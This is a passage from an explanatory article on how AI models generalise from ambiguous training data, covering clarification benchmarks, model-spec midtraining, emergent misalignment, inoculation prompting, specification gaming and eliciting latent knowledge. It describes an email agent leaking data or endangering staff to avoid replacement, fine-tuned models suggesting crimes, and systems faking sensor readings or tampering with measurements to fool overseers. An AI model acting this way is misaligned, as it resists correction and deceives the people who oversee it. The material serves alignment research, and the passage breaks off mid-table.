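| 4 billion parameters, trained | 61.0% | 74.1% | 49.1% |

Training had a large effect, although the last result is less surprising because the two database collections share some types of ambiguity. The trained model also listed too many readings. On clear questions about a passage, only 40.7% of its answers matched the correct one. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, listing extra readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That is reasonable when a person can pick from the list, but the list is less help to an agent that has to delete one of two files.

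### Too many questions and too few

Long tasks show more clearly how failing to ask a question affects an agent's results. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could complete and removed one or two details from the instructions. It then let the agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. For tasks that involve choosing and using software tools, the table shows the percentage that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

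| Model | Full instructions | One detail removed | Same, with questions | Two details removed | Same, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

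The scores of 100 arise because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that all three of these models had completed, so the drops are more informative. Letting the models ask questions recovered only part of each drop.

Pu and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models asked too few. Vague wording could be worse than a missing detail, because agents often made a confident wrong assumption when the instructions referred to "the file" without naming it, whereas leaving the detail out entirely sometimes led them to ask. The fruit lesson is like the vague wording, because nothing in it looks incomplete.

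Programming agents make similar mistakes. According to *ClarEval* (2026), their most common failure when they get only one turn is to pick a likely meaning and write the code without mentioning the alternatives. For instance, an agent may assume that "clean up the data" means deleting every row with a missing value. Other agents notice that something is wrong but ask a question like "Can you provide more details?", which doesn't tell the user what is missing.

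Simply telling a model to ask doesn't solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to get the missing information. Their training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log p(correct answer, given the reply) − log p(correct answer, without it)

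A separate model with fixed parameters calculates both probabilities. Suppose this model gives the right label for the banana a probability of 1/2. If the learner asks whether colour matters and the reply raises the probability to 1, the gain is log 2, or one bit. If it asks the teacher to "say more" and learns nothing useful, the gain is zero. A second reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous, so that the learner also learns when to ask.

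People are an imperfect standard here too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person told another what to build. The builders hardly ever asked about ambiguous wording. One builder heard "the same thing", went ahead without checking, and then found that much of the work had to be mirrored. A model that imitates such conversations will also learn to go ahead without asking.

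### Is it only a matter of motivation?

Christiano's reasoner already has two classifications and only has to judge them. In practice, a model usually has to come up with the second one itself, and instructions alone are often not enough to make it do so. The model with 235 billion parameters was explicitly told to look for other readings of the database requests, yet it found all of them less than a fifth of the time. The vague questions are also evidence of limited ability, because a model that lacked only motivation would ask about the right thing once it was told to ask.

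Other results favour Christiano. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete the same tasks when given full instructions, but one asked too often and the other too rarely, which looks more like a difference in habits than in understanding. Saparina and Lapata also cite Choi and colleagues (2025) on models that deliberately misread ambiguous wording to advance their own goals over the user's intentions. A model could hardly do this without noticing that the wording has a second reading.

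Saparina and Lapata's small model outperformed one almost 60 times its size after training on a few thousand requests. It may have started to use knowledge it already had, or it may have learned which kinds of ambiguity tend to appear in such requests. Its success on the unfamiliar collection doesn't show which, because some of the same kinds of ambiguity appear there.

A model that is very good at inferring what people mean from a prompt may still not learn the intended category from fine-tuning. In a prompt, the model can use its knowledge of people to interpret the examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters until its outputs fit the examples, and ordinary fine-tuning includes no step in which the model considers what the developers probably meant. Shown the strawberry, the apple, the cherry and the carrot in a prompt, the model might correctly explain that the user probably meant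 fruit, but training on the same four objects could still teach it to pick out red things.

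## What does fine-tuning teach when its examples fit several values?

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers without explaining why they are good. Suppose they train a model to say that it prefers cream cheese to Brie, because they want it to favour things that most people can afford. Cream cheese is also more American than Brie, so the model could instead learn to favour American things, or learn only some opinions about cheese. All three lessons fit the examples, but they lead to different answers when someone asks about cars or paintings.

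Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this example in *Model Spec Midtraining* to test whether a model learns the intended value if it has read the reasons beforehand. Some AI companies write a "model spec" or constitution, a document describing how their models should behave. The researchers added a midtraining stage between pretraining (when a model learns from a vast amount of general text) and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model learns from artificially written documents that discuss the spec and explain the reasons behind it.

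### Two models and the same cheese

Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, but one explained the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec consistently preferred more affordable items when asked about art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the American culture spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

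The cheese conversations were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents. To test whether the documents would have the same effect without the cheese conversations, the researchers trained other copies on only the documents and general instructions. These copies showed the values less strongly than copies that were also trained on the cheese conversations. The researchers ran each condition with four random seeds.

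Later in 2026, Baines, Bostock and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. They calculated how much the documents and the cheese achieved together beyond their separate effects:

T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T measures how strongly a model shows the value. Suppose T is 0.50 with neither, 0.55 with the cheese, 0.60 with the documents and 0.80 with both. The separate effects add up to 0.15, which would give 0.65, so the combination contributes another 0.15. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese.

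Of the twelve results, from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for America, at 0.16, but none for affordability. In three models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese than with it. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of this variation may be chance. Still, reading the reasons seems to settle the ambiguity in some models but not others.

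### From conversations to actions

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. A model works as a company's email agent and learns from the emails that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning examples were conversations with one question and one answer, so they fitted both "talk sensibly about being replaced" and "accept being replaced". The spec explained why fear of termination can distort a model's judgement, and drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

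The table shows how often two models chose a harmful action. The middle column shows the rates after fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, a method based on one stage of OpenAI's "deliberative alignment".

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning only | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar figures, except that the 7% for Qwen3 became 11%. The improvement over fine-tuning is therefore very large for one model and small for the other. Midtraining also cut the number of fine-tuning examples needed for the same performance by a factor of 10 to 60. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached nearly zero with or without midtraining, so the test could no longer distinguish the two methods.

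A written rule can be ambiguous too. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations, and one added more detailed rules, matching the length of the spec with explanations. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with detailed rules, and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2%, and 0%.

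### Profit or the Charter?

The main experiment by Baines and colleagues takes place in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. The clerks might always choose the cheapest crew, which maximises profit, or they might follow a Charter that never mentions cost. Under the Charter, a crew must have enough skill, must have completed fewer than three voyages that week, and must have any speciality the voyage requires. Among the crews that qualify, the clerk chooses the one with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties.

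The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, a second on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a third on unrelated text. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter and profit favoured the same crew. They then tested the copies on assignments where the two favoured different crews.

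They also repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the ambiguous assignments (2%) with deciding cases that favoured the other motive. The table shows the results. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining documents | Fine-tuning assignments | Chose the Charter's crew | Chose the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | all ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| Profit | all ambiguous | 5% | 92% |
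| Unrelated | all ambiguous | 37% | 55% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% | 82% |
| Unrelated | 2% favour profit | 5% | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the Charter | 38% | 46% |
| Unrelated | 2% favour the Charter | 77% | 9% |

When all the assignments were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined the outcome. The 164 deciding cases then removed most of this effect in the Charter model, which followed the Charter only 8 percentage points more often than the model trained on unrelated text. Increasing midtraining from 190 million to a billion tokens (words or parts of words) raised its score only from 13% to 17%.

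In the paper's results, the profit model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's, although the paper describes the preference as reversing in both directions. It also chose the cheapest crew far more often than the model that had read unrelated text. This was the only significant resistance the researchers found, and it comes from a single training run.

A good learner should respond to deciding cases, though Baines and colleagues treat the reversal as a sign that midtraining is brittle. Once 164 assignments favour profit, profit fits all 8,192 examples and the Charter fits only 8,028. If a Bayesian learner thinks each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the deciding cases favour profit by a factor of 9¹⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁶, which no reasonable prior could outweigh. If the developers meant those labels, the model was right to change. If one careless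 person had mislabelled all 164, the independence assumption would be wrong, but the learner couldn't tell this from the examples.

Another of their experiments is better evidence of brittleness. In it, 80% of the assignments were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured profit. Because the unambiguous assignments were evenly split, a learner with a strong prior could have kept it. Yet most of the effect of midtraining disappeared in both directions. The models might have learned to imitate the even split, or to look for a third rule that explained it.

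The 164 deciding cases seem to have taught the Charter model a third rule, between the two motives that the researchers had written about. The model still chose the Charter's crew fairly often when that crew cost little more than the cheapest one, but much less often as the difference in price grew. When it was trained only on ambiguous assignments, its choices hardly depended on the price.

### What the chat answers missed

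Baines and colleagues also questioned the two Charter models, one fine-tuned only on ambiguous assignments and the other on the mixture with 2% favouring profit. Both answered questions about the Charter's rules about equally well, and both listed those rules when asked how they would choose a crew. Their answers also favoured rules over profit about equally often, on questions such as whether to order from the supplier entitled to the next order under a fairness policy or from a cheaper one. A developer who relied on these answers would have thought the models much the same, although one followed the Charter in 90% of assignments and the other in 13%.

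Examples can also be ambiguous about how much of a code of conduct they teach. The Charter has seven rules for choosing between crews, and two of them never determined the answer in the fine-tuning assignments. The assignments therefore fitted following the whole Charter and following only the other five rules equally well. For this test, the researchers used only assignments in which following the Charter cost more, so the choice between the Charter and profit was no longer ambiguous. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules in 53% of cases after reading about the Charter, and in 19% after reading unrelated text. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

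Midtraining also worked less well without worked examples. In a 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ambiguous assignments, midtraining on documents about the Charter raised the rate of following it from 22% to 65%. The rate rose only to 37% when the documents described the rules but never worked through a case to a decision. Some of the benefit of midtraining may therefore come from additional demonstrations rather than the model's understanding of the reasons.

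The researchers found similar limits with "Python 4", an invented version of the Python programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons. They taught models eight rules through documents, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four. On problems designed to require the other four, the largest model's use of them fell from 75% before fine-tuning to 50% after 1,024 examples. The model seems to have learned partly from the absence of those rules in the programs, much as a person who sees no banana among the examples might infer that the category is "red fruit".

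Reinforcement learning weakened the influence of midtraining further. The researchers trained another model with a reward for choosing the right crew instead of written assignments, again using only ambiguous cases. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, they estimated that midtraining increased Charter-following by 34% with ordinary fine-tuning and 8% with reinforcement learning. When it did reason in writing, the Charter model often narrowed down the crews using the rules, which it sometimes quoted word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

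### Why OpenAI found so little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports mostly negative results from a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations, and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. The documents included news features, textbook chapters and film plots. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to solve reasoning problems through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

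On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the three copies ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on textbook questions and mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. The copies that had read either set of documents did at least as well as the copy that had read none, and on one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. When the copies were tested as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

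Li and colleagues had more success than OpenAI with about an eighth as much text, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. Li and colleagues' documents explained how the model itself should behave and why, whereas OpenAI's described choices made by fictional systems. More importantly, OpenAI's later training consisted of mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, with no examples of good conduct that the documents could help the model interpret.

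Baines and colleagues did provide such examples, and their documents had a strong effect, which weakened when some examples contradicted the documents. They repeated the email-agent experiment with some examples that went against the spec. When these made up 2% of the examples, the midtrained Qwen2.5 behaved harmfully in 31% of cases, up from 6%, compared with 65% for a version without midtraining. At 20%, the midtrained version reached 67%, the same as before any safety training. Midtraining gave some protection here, but accurate fine-tuning data was still necessary.

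### Insecure code or harm in general?

The cheese and dispatch examples were ambiguous by design. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a similar problem in examples that looked quite narrow. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment. "Write insecure code" and "be harmful" both fitted the data, and the model's behaviour moved some way towards the second.

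According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues did not find the effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational version teaches a model to write flawed code just as well, so flawed code alone can't be responsible. Giving users flawed code without a good reason harms them, and this harm seems to be what generalised.

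In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and also found it in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also produced broad misalignment, although a reward gives the model much less information than a written example.

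Emergently misaligned models do not always give harmful answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions on other subjects to test models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Between 27% and 35% of their answers counted as misaligned. Broad misalignment may also be weaker when the training data is more natural. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused it only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the model became slightly incoherent after fine-tuning. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

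Wang and colleagues studied what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns, many of which people can interpret. They trained it on text from before any fine-tuning and obtained 2.1 million patterns. Ten of these strongly affected misalignment, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent. The model therefore already had something like a concept of a harmful character, and fine-tuning made it more active. This may explain why about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

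Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. Few people would expect such examples to teach malice, so a developer would have had little reason to test for it.

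### Why the broad solution wins

By the size principle, people would probably generalise more narrowly from 6,000 examples that all concern programming. Ordinary fine-tuning can't produce this inference because it scores only the model's answer to each question, not how likely the question was to be asked. The missing examples about law or medicine therefore don't count against "be harmful", much as in weak sampling.

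That explains why the training data permit the broad solution, but not why models learn it. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated this by forcing a model to learn only the narrow behaviour. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

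Adding good advice on other subjects did not separate bad medical advice from broad misalignment. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. With 12 good examples for each bad one, broad misalignment fell to zero, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers therefore changed what training minimised, to

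loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL on other subjects.

KL divergence here measures how much the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities differ from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. With a large enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A network can therefore represent the narrow behaviour, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

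Turner and colleagues then compared the narrow and broad solutions. The broad one fitted the medical examples better and needed a smaller change to the model's parameters. It was also more stable. They added random noise to each solution with the formula

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where x is the learned change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. The fit of the narrow solution deteriorated faster. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model went back to being broadly misaligned, much as the orientation networks tended to switch to colour on the diagonal images.

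It is surprising that the broad solution fits the medical examples better, because the narrow one ought to fit them equally well. In the discussion below the post, one of its authors suggested that a narrow model first has to recognise that a question is medical, and pays heavily when it fails to. Suppose the broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90. Its average loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. The narrow model gives it a probability of 0.95 for 99% of the questions, but misses the other 1% and gives it a probability of 0.0001. Its average loss is

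0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 9.21 ≈ 0.14,

which is higher, even though it does better on nearly every question.

A commenter objected that these models easily recognise medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. Another pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, an instruction that may be easier to learn than a rule with a condition. The author had presented the explanation as an untested guess. Turner and colleagues also leave open why pretraining gives models such an efficient representation of misalignment.

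### Removing a concept, or giving a reason for it

The KL penalty works, but developers need examples from every subject where they want the model to stay the same. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed removing the unwanted concept from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning. Networks seem to represent many concepts as directions. If h is the list of numbers that describes the activity at some point in the network, and v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the method replaces h with

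h − (h · v) v.

Suppose the first number stands for redness and the second for being a fruit. Removing the redness direction changes an object's h from (3, 4) to (0, 4), so training can't use its colour to fit the label. This is a more exact version of turning the fruit pictures grey. It needs no deciding cases, but someone must find the direction and recognise that the concept is unwanted. Removing one direction may also leave others with the same effect, since Wang and colleagues found ten patterns that affected misalignment.

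Tan and colleagues proposed inoculation prompting, which changes the context of the training examples instead of intervening in the network. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. The researchers then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example and left it out of the tests. The model then answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

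Asking for a habit during training can prevent a model from learning it. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that a model told to speak Spanish already assigns Spanish answers a high probability, so training does little to change how it behaves without the instruction. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn them. In the fruit lesson, a teacher might say "for now, pick red things" before showing the examples. The learner could then attribute the colours to the instruction and wouldn't need to learn a lasting preference for red.

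With the same method, a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", substantially reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks or unpopular tastes. The models still learned those narrow behaviours. For insecure code, a more specific instruction about subtle errors also worked, but a similar-looking one that didn't mention errors had no such effect. This supports the idea that the instruction works by giving a reason for the behaviour. It would also explain why training on insecure code for educational purposes caused little misalignment in the original experiments, since the user's request already gave a reason for the flaws.

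Inoculation has side effects and limits. In GPT-4.1, the instruction to speak Spanish made the model worse at learning to write in capitals, although this didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model. The developer also has to describe the unwanted behaviour in advance, at least roughly. Even then, the broad behaviour can return. When Tan and colleagues told inoculated models "You write insecure code" during testing, the models sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, although that instruction had not appeared in training and did not ask for anything malicious. They could not explain this.

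## What if nobody can label the case that decides?

Developers can't inoculate a model against behaviour they haven't foreseen. Foreseeing it is harder when a system searches for members of a category instead of sorting objects that people give it, because it may find something nobody thought of. A person who sees the result can usually still tell when it is wrong. Sometimes they can't, and then asking them for a label makes matters worse.

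### Sorting fruit and buying it

Suppose the teacher means fruit, but a system has learned "red object" from the strawberry, the apple and the cherry as examples and the carrot as a counterexample. If its job is to sort red strawberries, apples and cherries from yellow carrots, it will make no mistakes. Then a shop asks it to supply 100 members of the category as cheaply as possible. Strawberries cost 10 cents each and red plastic beads cost 1 cent. The system spends $1 instead of $10 and delivers 100 beads, none of which are fruit.

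This can happen even if beads are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of the red objects on sale and the rest are fruit. A system that buys a red object at random will be wrong 1% of the time. If it compares n random offers and takes the cheapest, it will be wrong whenever at least one of them is a bead, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Offers compared | Chance of buying a bead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
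| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The system has learned the same category in every row, and only the amount of searching differs. A good score on randomly chosen objects is therefore a poor predictor of how well the system will do as a buyer. The conservative concept, "red fruit", would have excluded the beads.

Searching can also help the teacher. If the system shows her the cheapest item before buying it, she will see a bead, which is a deciding case between "fruit" and "red object". The system can find the bead even if "fruit" isn't among its candidate categories. But she may have to check many items, since after the beads there may be red buttons and red bottle tops.

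### Smiling faces

The animatronic figures that Soares and Fallenstein worried about resemble an older example. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then building a more intelligent system to bring about whatever the first one recognised. Yudkowsky (2008) objected in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a powerful enough system might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

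In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accuses Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth, and of confusing reinforcement learning in general with one simple kind of neural network. A better recogniser could certainly learn to reject smiley faces, since anyone can label them. But Soares argues that the system would then turn to the next best option. If the designers require real humans, it may drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Soares says Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw in his original suggestion.

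Soares explains the problem with three quantities: how many human-shaped things look happy, how big they are on average, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all of human experience, happy-looking things have been people roughly two metres tall who matter a great deal. Hibbard's goal depends only on the first quantity. With 70,000 kilograms of material, a system could make 1,000 figures of 70 kilograms each or 10 million figures of 7 grams each, and the 10 million tiny figures would together score 10,000 times as high.

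Yudkowsky calls this kind of problem "edge instantiation", in which the highest-scoring way to achieve a goal lies at an extreme of what is possible. Soares compares it to linear programming, where a best solution can always be found at a corner of the permitted region. An "unforeseen maximum" is a highest-scoring solution that the designers had not considered. The molecular smiley faces could be both, but a solution can be unforeseen without being extreme. In a 2002 experiment that Soares describes, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby machines. The result fitted "produces an oscillating signal in this laboratory" but not "oscillates by itself".

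Taylor and colleagues say that neural networks still make confident mistakes on other odd cases even after engineers add many correctly labelled ones to the training data. They also say that people may find the odd cases difficult to judge.

### A sandwich, or a photograph and a rock

Their sandwich example shows how a person's judgement can become part of the problem. Designers want a system to put food in a room. They place various objects on a scale in front of a camera, and label the readings from food as good and the rest as bad. They might also have someone in the room press a button whenever there is food. These examples fit two categories, "there is food in the room" and "everything checked looks as if there is food in the room".

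The deciding case is a room with a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight on the scale, and a person who has fallen for the trick. If the designers think of this trick, they can set it up and label it as bad, but otherwise the fooled person will press the button. Extra sensors make the trick harder, but the rival category then becomes "looks like food to the larger set of sensors".

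Taylor and colleagues sketch a goal based on the system's model of the world instead of its sensor readings. Let G be a state in which there is certainly a sandwich, because a person put one there. Let φ(s) be a short list of numbers that summarises a state s. The system then tries to maximise

U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖,

so a state scores higher the closer its summary is to the summary of G. If φ keeps whatever helps to predict later observations, it should separate the sandwich from the photograph, because moving the camera would reveal the paper.

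A system could defeat this by connecting its sensors to a virtual world, where the sandwich would look real from every angle. To prevent that, Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly. Just before entering the virtual world, the system could still look around and find no sandwich, so its summary should be far from a real sandwich's, perhaps 10 units away. If a single step can change the summary by at most 3 units, the virtual sandwich's summary will be at least 7 units from the real one's. The argument seems weaker if the system can enter the virtual world gradually. Taylor and colleagues say the idea needs to be formalised and tested.

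### Asking the system what it has worked out

Another approach is to train the system to answer questions about things its sensors don't show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. A network called the predictor uses the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. The plan may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and the video may look good because the plan replaces the diamond with a fake.

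To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They propose adding a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on plans simple enough that they can be confident of the answers.

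At least two reporters would get every training question right. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's information into human terms, so it gives the true answer. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | yes | yes | yes |
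| A thief takes it in view of the camera | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after rigging the camera to show it | no | yes | yes |

The stolen diamond in the last row is a deciding case, but labelling it would be worse than leaving it out, because the person's "yes" agrees with the human simulator and rules out the direct translator. In the fruit lesson, a correct label for the banana could never rule out the category the teacher meant. Here the label is wrong because the candidates disagree, and rechecking it won't help if the person can see only the video.

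If training produces the human simulator, the search for good plans will again favour any plan that convincingly fakes what the camera shows, even if the system has no desire to deceive anyone.

### Better labels move the problem

Christiano and colleagues develop their ideas as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would fail. One of the builder's proposals is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then provide the labels. The operator knows what happened, so these labels rule out "what an observer would believe".

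Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer will give the wrong answer, but one that simulates a person checking all 100 will match the operator's label. Even that reporter will miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

Giving the operator AI assistants would let people label more tricks, but the rival category would then become "what the best-informed people would believe". Similarly, a new version of gruit still fit the examples after each new label. But "what people would believe" is not an artificial category, so a learner could easily come to use it.

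The builder also considers having people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, so that they could understand everything that the predictor does. But that model might contain nothing a person would recognise as a diamond, so people would still need a way to translate it.

### Penalising the human simulator

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so the builder next tries adding a penalty that would be higher for the human simulator. The most obvious candidate is a penalty on complexity, because a human simulator must contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while a direct translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor.

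The breaker replies that the predictor may be enormous. A human simulator might take 10 million parameters, and a translator for a small predictor only 1 million. But a predictor that represents the room atom by atom might need a translator with 20 million, while the simulator would stay the same size because it uses only the actions and the video. If the predictor is large enough, a penalty on complexity could therefore favour the simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

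A penalty on computation time is more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, so a direct translator can reuse its results, while a human simulator has to compute what a person would conclude from the video. But finding the relevant results in a huge predictor could also be slow, and the training questions may require little human reasoning. Very hard questions might not help either, because neither reporter might be able to answer them, such as when the answer depends on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

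The builder can also penalise a reporter for relying on "downstream" results, which the predictor calculates late, with the predicted video last. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. A direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft, but a human simulator has to wait until the predictor has calculated whether the rip will be visible.

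In the breaker's counterexample, a more careful thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter can therefore answer sooner than the direct translator if it says "yes" as soon as either the diamond is certain to stay or people are certain to believe that it will.

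Two further proposals use other differences between the reporters. One would penalise a reporter for working with many predictors. This would favour the direct translator, which should work with only one predictor because it depends on how that predictor represents things. A human simulator can work with any predictor that produces a video, but it could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsensical answers with any other. This check would add little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might.

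The builder could also look for inconsistencies. If a reporter mentions tampering in one case but not in a nearly identical case where the tampering is harder to see, it may be simulating a person. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the consistency checks. Christiano and colleagues consider the breaker's argument far from conclusive, because giving consistent false answers might take much more computation than giving true ones.

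These counterexamples show that each penalty could fail, but not that it would fail in an ordinary network. Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that works on today's systems might fail on more capable ones with little warning. In December 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case is possible at perhaps 50%.

### Measurement tampering in experiments

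To test whether a detector can find cases that fool every check, researchers need to know the correct answers but hide them from the detector. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four text datasets for this purpose in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each example comes with several measurements of whether something is true. The measurements are always right in a "trusted" part of the data, but in the rest they are sometimes all positive even though the true answer is no.

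One dataset turns the SmartVault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list and then lets a "robber" and a "protector" change things. It ends by measuring the greatest shine and hardness in the vault and printing the contents. A program might remove the diamond, leave a rock that is just as hard, and alter the shine measurement and printed contents to match.

Another dataset contains ordinary programming errors. In one example, a function should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, which fit both "adds" and "doubles the first number". 1 + 3 would be a deciding case, because the function returns 2 instead of 4.

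Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to tell true positives from false ones using the models' internal activity. Their score is the probability that a detector ranks a random true positive above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

One method looks for failed tampering. Suppose an attempt to fool three sensors has a 90% chance of fooling each one, independently of the others. All three will be fooled in 73% of attempts, and the sensors will disagree in 27%. A detector can learn what these inconsistent cases have in common and look for the same signs when every measurement is positive. But a system that tampered only when sure of success would leave no inconsistent cases to learn from.

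Another method removes the direction in the model's activity that indicates positive measurements, then trains a detector on what is left. This is similar to removing an unwanted concept during fine-tuning. Roger and colleagues compared all the methods with simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted examples, and the table summarises the results.

| What the detector has to judge | What the measurements check | Result |
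|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is still in the vault | shine, hardness and printed contents | four methods beat the baselines |
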